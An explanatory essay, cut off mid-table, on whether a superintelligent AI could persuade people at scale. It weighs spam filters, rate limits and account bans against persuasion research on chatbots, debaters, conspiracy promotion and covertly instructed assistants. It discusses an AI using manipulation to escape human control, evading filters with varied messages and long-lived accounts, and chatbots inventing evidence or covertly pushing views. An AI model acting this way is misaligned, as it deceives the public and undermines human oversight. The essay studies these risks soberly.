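# Could a superintelligence with internet access persuade people at scale? What detection and rate limits can stop

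## The dispute, and the arithmetic of a mass persuasion campaign

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including social ones. Nobody has built one yet. Writers who worry about what one might do often start with talk, because it requires no body, factory or weapons. An AI with an internet connection could write emails, place calls and join comment threads with millions of people at once, tailoring each conversation to the person. Other writers think this picture leaves out existing defenses, such as software that discards junk mail, phone companies that block robocalls, and staff who find and close false accounts.

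The success of a mass persuasion campaign would depend partly on how persuasive an AI can be, and just as much on practical factors, such as how many messages one account may send in a day and how many people reply to a stranger.

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. It includes honest argument, such as a nurse convincing a patient to get vaccinated. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Fraud is deception to get money, credentials or access. A caller who commits fraud may sound as kind as the nurse while posing as the patient's bank to get a password.

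### Millions of phone calls

In 2021, a commenter on an internet forum disputed an essay posted there. The essay had argued that people who think a lot about AI overrate intelligence, and that much of what gives anyone power over the world comes from other things. The commenter replied that a superintelligence with an internet connection could hold millions of personalised, charismatic phone conversations at the same time, convincing or conning people as it liked. The commenter added that it could also use the connection to find unknown software flaws and break into computers, or to do all the world's remote jobs at once.

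The essayist answered that this scenario pits a single superintelligence against today's spam detection, or really that of twenty years ago. Nobody can mass-call the whole world now, because so many people have tried. Companies also limit the requests they accept from any one internet address, which makes some kinds of hacking too expensive to be worthwhile. The essayist expected defences to be as capable as a superintelligence by the time one exists, and argued that intelligence helps only in contests against other intelligence, which favour incumbents.

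This reply involves two kinds of defence, spam filters and rate limits. A spam filter is software that decides whether to deliver, set aside or refuse a message. It relies on some judgement about the message or its sender, so a cleverer message may get through. A rate limit caps how many actions one account, number or address may take in a given time. Under a limit of fifty emails a day, the fifty-first fails however well it is written, and the sender needs a second account to get around the limit.

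The reply also conflates a claim about the present with a forecast. One can check whether filters and limits stop most mass contact today, but the forecast that defences will have caught up by the time a superintelligence arrives is a guess about who will own the strongest AI systems and how they will use them. That guess looks reasonable if email providers and phone companies run AI about as capable as the attacker's, but much less so if one system is far ahead of all the others, which seems to be roughly what the commenter had in mind.

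The essayist also objected that a machine would be bad at charming people. People understand each other by using their own brains as a model of the other person's, and a computer might never be able to run such a model efficiently. The commenter replied that people had opened up even to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back on them as questions, so a system that had studied ELIZA and practised on many people should do better. Later experiments have supported the commenter, but they don't answer the point about spam, because even a very persuasive system still has to get its messages through to people.

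### Where the worry comes from

Social skill has been part of the idea of superintelligence for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined the term as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards its preferred courses of action. The commenter's examples from 2021 (phone calls, break-ins, remote jobs) match three of the six.

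An AI also need not start out with the social skills. Bostrom argues that a system that was strong only at AI research might use that ability to develop the other skills.

Bostrom's definition of a superpower matters to the dispute about spam filters. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Talking better than the best human salesman would fall well short of that. The AI would have to overcome all the defences together, including spam filters, banks' fraud departments and any AI systems the banks run. An AI with the social manipulation superpower therefore beats the defenders by definition. The definition is useful for thinking through what such an AI could do, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build one, so a sceptic about mass persuasion can accept it without conceding anything.

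Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post on 25 October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman in general intelligence, and added that the results might be very strange. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reproduces the post beside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would win over a great many people, possibly including Musk. If Altman is right, the campaign that the commenter described could come before superintelligence, when the attacker's AI is better than people at persuasion but not especially good at tasks such as opening accounts without getting caught.

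### Six factors

A campaign of this kind relies on unsolicited contact, meaning messages or calls to people who did not ask for them. A simple product gives its yield:

people changed = accounts × new contacts per account per day × days before removal × share delivered × share who engage × share who change

The first three factors give the number of messages or calls the campaign sends. "Days before removal" is how long an account lasts before the provider closes it. The share delivered is the fraction that gets past the spam filter or call blocker. The share who engage is the fraction of recipients who read the message and answer, or who pick up and stay on the line. These five factors determine the campaign's reach, the number of people who receive a message or call and pay attention to it. Persuasive skill in the ordinary sense, the ability to change the mind of someone who is already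 listening, matters only after that.

To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose an operator has 10,000 accounts, each of which contacts 50 new people a day and survives for 20 days. That makes 10 million contacts. If half of the messages arrive, 5 million people receive one. If 2% of those people engage, that makes 100,000, and if 10% of those who engage change their minds, the campaign persuades 10,000 people.

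If the AI were perfectly persuasive, everyone who engaged with it would be convinced, and the result would rise to 100,000 people. Better persuasion could not raise it further, because the campaign already convinced one listener in ten and that share can grow at most tenfold. No argument can convince people who deleted the message or never received it. In this example, raising the share of people who engage could increase the result more than raising any other single share, in principle by a factor of fifty.

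This is the strongest part of the sceptic's case, but a superintelligence might improve the other factors as well as the last one. It might write ten million messages with no two alike, so that a filter has no repeated text to catch. It might work out whom to contact and what opening line each person would answer. It might also be good at acquiring accounts, and run each one so much like an ordinary person's that it lasts for months. Because the factors multiply, fairly modest gains in several of them do more than perfection in one. The table compares some invented cases.

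| Invented case | Contacts | Messages that arrive | People who engage | People who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 million | 5 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Perfect persuasion, all else the same | 10 million | 5 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Perfect persuasion, but accounts last one day | 500,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 accounts that last 40 days; 90% delivered, 10% engage, 20% change | 200 million | 180 million | 18 million | 3.6 million |

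In the third case, the provider closes accounts after a day, and a perfect persuader changes half as many people as the mediocre one in the first row. In the fourth, the AI convinces only one listener in five, but the campaign changes 360 times as many people as in the first row. Much of the disagreement between the commenter and the essayist is about which of these two cases is the better guess about the future. Multiplying the factors can't settle that, but it does show that even a well-supported claim about persuasiveness covers only one of the six factors.

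The ability to hold a million conversations at once is not a factor in the formula, but it removes a limit on labour. If each of the 100,000 people who engage in the starting case talks for 15 minutes, the conversations take 25,000 hours, or about 156 people working eight-hour days for the campaign's 20 days. Many organisations could staff a call centre of that size. The 18 million conversations in the last row would take about 14,000 people working for that campaign's full 40 days. At that scale, an AI that can hold any number of conversations at once has an advantage few human organisations could match, but only if the earlier factors in the formula already yield 18 million listeners.

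The formula is a simplification. It treats the factors as independent, but an operator who raises one will often lower another. An account that goes from 50 contacts a day to 200 draws more attention, and if it then lasts five days instead of 20, it still reaches only 1,000 people. The formula also counts a person twice if two accounts reach them, ignores anyone whom a convert goes on to convince, and gives a shopper the same weight as the administrator of a power grid. The shares in the example are made up, though the 2% who engage is at least plausible. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters, in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

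### What a conversation costs

Political scientists have a version of the same split. In 1992 John Zaller argued that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They noted that nearly all earlier studies had measured acceptance among people whom researchers had already got to pay attention, while political campaigns spend a great deal of their money getting that attention. Counting both steps, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary political advertising.

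These numbers look like a win for AI by a comfortable margin, and the way the team built them deserves some attention.

For the acceptance step, they ran two survey experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants had a short typed exchange with a chatbot, built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, that argued for a policy. Others watched a video of a person arguing for the same policy. The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, on whether undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, both immediately raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that remained some weeks later. The cost estimates use the five points that lasted. For every 100 people who have the conversation, the policy ends up with about five more supporters than it would otherwise have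 had.

To find out what it costs to get someone to talk to a political chatbot, the team then bought $199.74 of ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. The ads produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one statement. Including about five cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. Dividing by the five-point effect gives $74 per persuaded voter. In a second round, the ads offered $1 for taking part. The team spent $96.35 on advertising and $168 on gift cards and got 102 conversations, at $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded voter. Recruiting on Prolific cost about $2.39 per conversation, which gives the $48 per persuaded voter.

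The second figure depends on what counts as a conversation. Only 73 of the 102 people typed a second statement. Excluding the people who typed a single line and left, perhaps for the dollar, brings the cost back up to about $73.

The commenter of 2021 was right that an AI can talk to enormous numbers of people for very little money, but in these trials the talking was already a small part of the cost. An unpaid conversation cost $3.68, of which five cents paid for the AI's side and the rest, nearly 99%, went on finding someone willing to listen.

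The estimate for ordinary campaigning starts from the same five percentage points and cuts them sharply. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, unlike people waiting for an ad to end so they can watch a clip. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain for real YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used 1%, reasoning that field studies of campaigning often find tiny effects and that experts tend to overrate persuasion. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one voter in 2,000. They assumed a price of $50 per thousand showings, a figure from practitioners who had bought ads in the 2024 election cycle, although Google's own data gave $2.70 to $8.10. At five cents a showing and one convert per 2,000 showings, each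 persuaded voter costs $100.

They made no such cut for the chatbot, assuming that a conversation with someone who clicked on a Meta ad would work just as well as one with a paid participant on Prolific.

The ranking depends almost entirely on this difference in treatment. With no discount on either side, the ads would cost $1 per persuaded voter. With the experts' median of 14% in place of the minimum, they would cost about $7. Chatbots are cheaper than ads only if the ads keep less than roughly 2% of their laboratory effect, and at Google's lower prices the threshold falls further. Some difference is defensible, because a person who types replies to a chatbot is paying attention and a YouTube viewer may not be. But applying no discount to chatbots is generous, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared transcripts, the people on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing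 to engage than those who came through Meta. If chatbots kept half of their effect outside the laboratory, their cost would rise to between $96 and $148 per persuaded voter, leaving almost no advantage over even the heavily discounted ads.

The paper also gives costs "per vote", but the experiments measured support for particular policies. Someone who becomes more supportive of in-state tuition for undocumented students may still vote the same way.

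The $48 to $74 estimate is therefore best read as a favourable case for the chatbots of early 2025, compared with an unfavourable case for the alternative. The figures on scale are more reliable because they depend less on guesses about what people are thinking. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain only about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 users saw the ad that offered a dollar, and 73 of them (0.9%) typed at least two statements. Showing the same ad to 130 million American adults, about half of the total, would yield an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people, for about $4 million. Even 57,000 may be too high, since the ads came from a university, and people respond to universities more readily than to most strangers.

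By comparison, a month of unskippable YouTube ads would reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000 of them. That is 500 per million people who see the ad, close to the chatbot's rate of about 440. YouTube viewers see the whole ad but mostly ignore it, while most Meta users who see the chatbot's ad never start the conversation.

The Meta trial also gives real values for two factors of the formula. If 0.9% of people engage and 5% of those convert, the five million messages delivered in the invented example would produce about 2,200 converts instead of 10,000. If everyone who engaged converted, the total would be about 44,000. Among the 130 million adults, a chatbot that convinced everyone who talked to it would win over 1.1 million, and the remaining 99% would have scrolled past. It would also be very cheap, at about $3.70 per convert.

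The evidence on acceptance has changed since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models directly against campaign advertisements because earlier work had used too few models, most of them outdated. It describes AI as a powerful alternative for persuasion. If the lasting effect were ten points instead of five, the cost per persuaded voter would halve, assuming the cost of finding a listener stayed the same.

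That is the price for an honest advertiser. An operator with thousands of false accounts pays for accounts and phone numbers, and for replacing them when providers shut them down, instead of buying attention from Meta. This could cost far less or far more, depending on how well the defences work. When users start the conversation, the persuader pays nothing to reach them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading AI chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Those people start the conversations themselves, so spam filters and limits on unsolicited contact don't apply to the chatbots' answers.

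## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and how much further it could go

Researchers have measured the last of the formula's six factors, the share of listeners who change their minds, better than the other five. In most experiments, people who take surveys for pay rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, type back and forth with a chatbot for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated or doesn't chat at all. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of ten points might mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move.

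### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the model argued for one of 707 political positions. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. Participants who only read a 200-word message from an AI moved about 70% as far as those who had a conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

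The team varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

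The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a separate reward model to predict which replies would persuade a person most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the best predicted score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from roughly six points to nine, about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily.

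The most effective of the eight instructions told the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that campaigners rate highly did worse than that basic instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences.

Personalisation added very little. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had described a possible "manipulation machine" that would infer people's personalities from the texts they consume and target their individual weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more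 than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These experiments show that a short questionnaire adds little when a chatbot already responds to what each person types, but they didn't test an AI that has read ten years of someone's messages.

Making the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version. The errors look like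 a by-product of saying more. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about presidential candidates are probably harder to shift than opinions about policies that people rarely discuss. In a study that *Nature* published in the same month, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 citizens exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue, reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of that remained a month later. Smithsonian magazine reported that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris,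 and Harris supporters a little over two towards Trump.

In Canada and Poland, where the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections, the shift was around ten points. It also reached double figures in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The shift in the US presidential race may have been smaller because Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the effects don't depend on catching people off guard. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, despite instructions to stick to facts.

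The chatbot in the cost study of early 2025 only matched a campaign video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* repeated the comparison with seven newer models and 19,145 participants, and the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. They raised the share of people in favour of in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so the team adjusted an estimate from their earlier work. That comparison gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least.

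These figures look larger than those in the British experiments partly because they count everyone who moves into support, even by a small amount. The comparison is also between a video of 30 to 60 seconds and a conversation in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. A campaign that could hold voters' attention for that long might do better with a longer video.

### AI against champion debaters

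A better test of superhuman persuasion compares AI with people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, who were not told whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, and the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 survey workers.

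| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was 13 to 14 points, larger than any individual human's. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

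The debaters had competed for years at the highest level, yet they scored only 3.6 points higher than randomly chosen survey workers. The AI outscored the debaters by more than that.

Between the first and second experiments, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they moved people only about one point further, a difference that could easily be chance.

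Hackenburg and colleagues' other change was to cap the AI at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With the cap, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way. The AI therefore argued about as well as a coached champion at similar length and speed, and it was ahead in the ordinary version because it could write five times as much without making anyone wait.

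The rules of the experiment may have widened this gap a little, because nobody could paste in text and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster than these debaters.

### Why more facts persuade more

The content of the extra words seems to have mattered. Information density, the number of checkable factual claims an AI makes in a conversation, was about 12 for the slowed AI and about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AIs. Participants rated the slowed AI much lower for strong arguments and for teaching them something, but only somewhat lower for making them feel understood.

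The same pattern had appeared in the *Science* experiments, where each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories and found that their effect dropped substantially only when researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or evidence.

Nobody knows exactly why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument the listener cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a good case, without weighing the claims. These explanations fit the present data about equally well, but they have different consequences for a more capable AI. If only one of the claims persuades the listener, an AI that could guess which one would need far fewer words.

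There is also some evidence against the whole account. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that instructing models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost by half, from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change people's views more. Views did change more when the AI suggested a concrete action, but it may have made such suggestions to people who were already changing their minds.

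Facts seem to matter even less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight approaches tested, the fact-heavy one changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. A version of the AI that could mix all the approaches increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. The changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures came mainly from people who already did, many of whom needed prompting more than an argument.

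The contest between the AI and the canvassers also tested whether they could get people to act. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children over seven years. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. The AI's effect was three times as large, but participants were giving away small sums they had just received from the researchers. This is weak evidence that an AI could persuade someone to give away their savings. When the team offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on what people gave.

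The effects on opinions faded as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that even the immediate effects may be hard to reproduce outside paid surveys.

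### Whether truth has an advantage

If persuasion depends on facts, a liar should be at a disadvantage, because fewer facts support false positions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI, which was allowed to lie, to argue for or against it.

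In the first study, with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o complied with the request almost every time and got similar results. After a conversation full of invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was controlling people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aeroplanes. Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that debunked them.

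People don't seem to notice the falsehoods. In the debater experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. But making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. In the fourth study by Costello and colleagues, 89% of the claims that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made for the conspiracies were false and belief rose by 16 points, while 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's were false and belief rose by 23 points.

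Arguing for the truth worked better in some other respects. Belief changes of 40 points or more were over twice as common when the AI argued against the theory as when it argued for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, and the participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. Far fewer people were willing to post in favour of a theory on social media after hearing the case against it, while hearing the case for it had only a small effect on posting, even when it had changed what they believed.

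Developers can also give truth an advantage. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. This was partly because in about 15% of the conversations it failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. The remaining effect came largely from true statements arranged to mislead. Even without that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories and tended to argue against them instead. These safeguards are useful against someone who rents a commercial model, but not against an attacker who controls the model or a superintelligence that wants people to believe something false.

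### A limit that does not depend on intelligence

The experiments can't show what a much more capable system would do. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 economic theory paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, gives a limit that holds for any persuader, however clever, as long as the listener meets certain conditions. "Bayesian" refers to the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence.

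Their main example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which tests to run and whom to question, but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

Without any evidence, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 30% and acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, such as one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it would point to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% for each of these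 60 defendants and convicts them all, without making any mistake in reasoning.

No investigation can produce more than 60. For a listener who reasons correctly, evidence that might raise a belief must also be capable of lowering it, and the possible results have to average out to the starting belief. If the judge convicts in a share *s* of cases, and believes in guilt with a probability of at least 0.5 in each, then those cases alone contribute at least 0.5 × *s* to the average. The average is 0.3, so *s* can be at most 0.6. More generally,

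largest share persuaded = starting belief ÷ belief needed to act

whenever the starting belief is the lower of the two. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a caller is really from the bank, and who would hand over a password only at 90%, should do so at most 11% of the time. The persuader's intelligence does not come into it.

This limit applies to the average over all cases, including those where the facts support the persuader. The judge in the example convicts every guilty defendant. Similarly, an AI with strong evidence for something true could convince every listener without exceeding the limit. But it couldn't win more than 60% of the time when averaged over true and false claims.

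The conditions are demanding. The judge has to start with an accurate estimate of how common guilt is, understand how the investigation produces its results, and draw the right conclusion from them. The prosecutor can't lie or hide an unfavorable result, and the 50% threshold has to stay fixed.

The limit no longer applies if the judge is credulous and treats any result that points to guilt as proof, because the prosecutor can then design an investigation that always points to guilt and win all 100 cases.

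An undetected liar can do the same even to a judge who reasons perfectly. Suppose that most prosecutors investigate flawlessly and report honestly, but a fraction *q* of them say "guilty" every time, and the judge can't tell which kind is speaking. On hearing "guilty", the judge should put the probability of guilt at 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*). As long as *q* is no more than three-sevenths, or about 43%, that probability is at least 50%, so the judge convicts and every liar wins every case. The limit of 60% still holds for all prosecutors taken together, but the liars exceed it because the judge trusts them as much as the honest ones. If *q* is any higher, the judge stops believing anyone, and the honest prosecutors lose their cases as well.

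The people in the conspiracy experiments were in much the same position as that judge, or a worse one. They didn't know that the AI's side had been chosen at random, and they could do little to check its claims during the conversation. So the limit is of little use for predicting how far an AI can persuade a stranger in fifteen minutes. It applies better when people can compare sources, find out who is speaking and remember who misled them before. If a campaign lied to millions of people, they would also learn to distrust messages of that kind.

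### How much headroom remains

In the debater experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. Even a perfect persuader could only about double that share. There is far more room to make the effect last longer. If the AI's initial 12.9-point effect had been permanent, its lasting effect would have been nearly seven times as large.

One reason to think AI could become much more persuasive is that these experiments are narrow. They mostly involve strangers typing to each other for a few minutes about public issues. People can influence each other more deeply, usually over weeks or months, as when cult recruiters get members to cut off their families or con artists get victims to hand over their savings. Few people are good at both gaining trust and marshalling evidence, and also have a therapist's patience and a salesman's timing. An AI could combine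 the skills of the best human persuaders and switch between them as needed. The petition experiments modestly support this idea, since the version that could mix approaches beat the best single approach by 2.5 percentage points.

Knowing more about each person might help more than the thin profiles did. Costello and colleagues estimated that the gap between an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory and one arguing against it ranged from 17.5 points among the least movable quarter of participants to 39.1 among the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction. An AI that could identify such people in advance would get better results without better arguments. If it could also work out which consideration would sway a given person, it might need to make fewer than 37 claims.

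Threats and bribes also count as persuasion in the broad sense. In the courtroom example, a bribe lowers the judge's threshold for convicting without changing the judge's belief. If the threshold falls to 30%, the judge convicts everybody. None of the experiments above let the AI offer people money for giving in or threaten to publish their secrets, but an AI with funds or stolen files could. This is more worrying for a few well-placed people than for the public at large, because paying a million people $100 each would cost $100 million, and many people who received threats would report them.

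The first argument against AI becoming much more persuasive is that scaling has diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, adding another ten points would take more than a millionfold increase. This estimate is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because it comes from models of 2025 and earlier, and better post-training could achieve the same gain with less computing power. But it suggests that making models bigger won't be enough by itself.

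Increasing information density also has limits. Going from about 12 claims to 37 added roughly four points. If that pattern held, adding another four would take about 110 claims in a conversation of six or seven replies, and at some point people stop reading. An honest AI is also limited by the evidence that exists, which is why GPT-4o did so badly when it had to argue for conspiracies truthfully. A dishonest AI can invent evidence, but in experiments so far, inventing more hasn't made AI more persuasive.

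Training feedback may also be scarce. An AI learning mathematics can check millions of attempts automatically, but one learning persuasion needs people to try to persuade. The 56,283 conversations used to train the reward model took more than 8,000 hours of people's time, at nine minutes each. The researchers in the debater study are withholding most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts with persuasion scores could help someone train a more persuasive model.

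This obstacle looks weaker for some actors than for others. Those 8,000 hours would cost around £100,000 at the £12 an hour that participants in the debater study earned, which a large AI company could easily afford. A company with hundreds of millions of users also sees how people respond to its chatbot every day. A superintelligence might understand people well enough to practise on simulated ones, although it would still need real people to check whether the simulations were accurate. Learning how to persuade people permanently would still be slow. Hackenburg and colleagues had to wait five to ten months to discover that most of their AI's effect had gone, and an AI learning from such results would have to wait as long for each one.

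The immediate effect of a short text conversation might double again, but a tenfold increase doesn't seem possible because there aren't enough unpersuaded listeners left. Larger effects might come from long relationships, intimate knowledge, and real rewards or punishments, but researchers have barely tested AI with any of these. To use them, an AI would need weeks of someone's attention, access to their private information, or money, in addition to eloquence.

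## Why laboratory persuasion has not carried over to the world

In nearly every experiment on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to listen, so close to 100% of them engage. When campaigns and researchers have approached people who hadn't already agreed to talk, usually only around 1% have engaged.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. He thinks this explains why a striking laboratory result can matter so little elsewhere. David Rand, who helped run the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, makes a similar point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

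### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

One way round the problem is to persuade people through a chatbot they already use. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested whether a more discreet chatbot could change its users' minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes how they built a full-featured assistant, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it.

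After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into two groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without those instructions.

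The team secretly instructed the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, then add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. They chose the topic to give the assistant a good chance of persuading people, since few Americans have firm views on basic income and it fits easily into talk about money and work. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and they could talk about whatever they liked.

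In the final survey, 632 of the people who had used the ordinary assistant were assigned one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those used in laboratory studies.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
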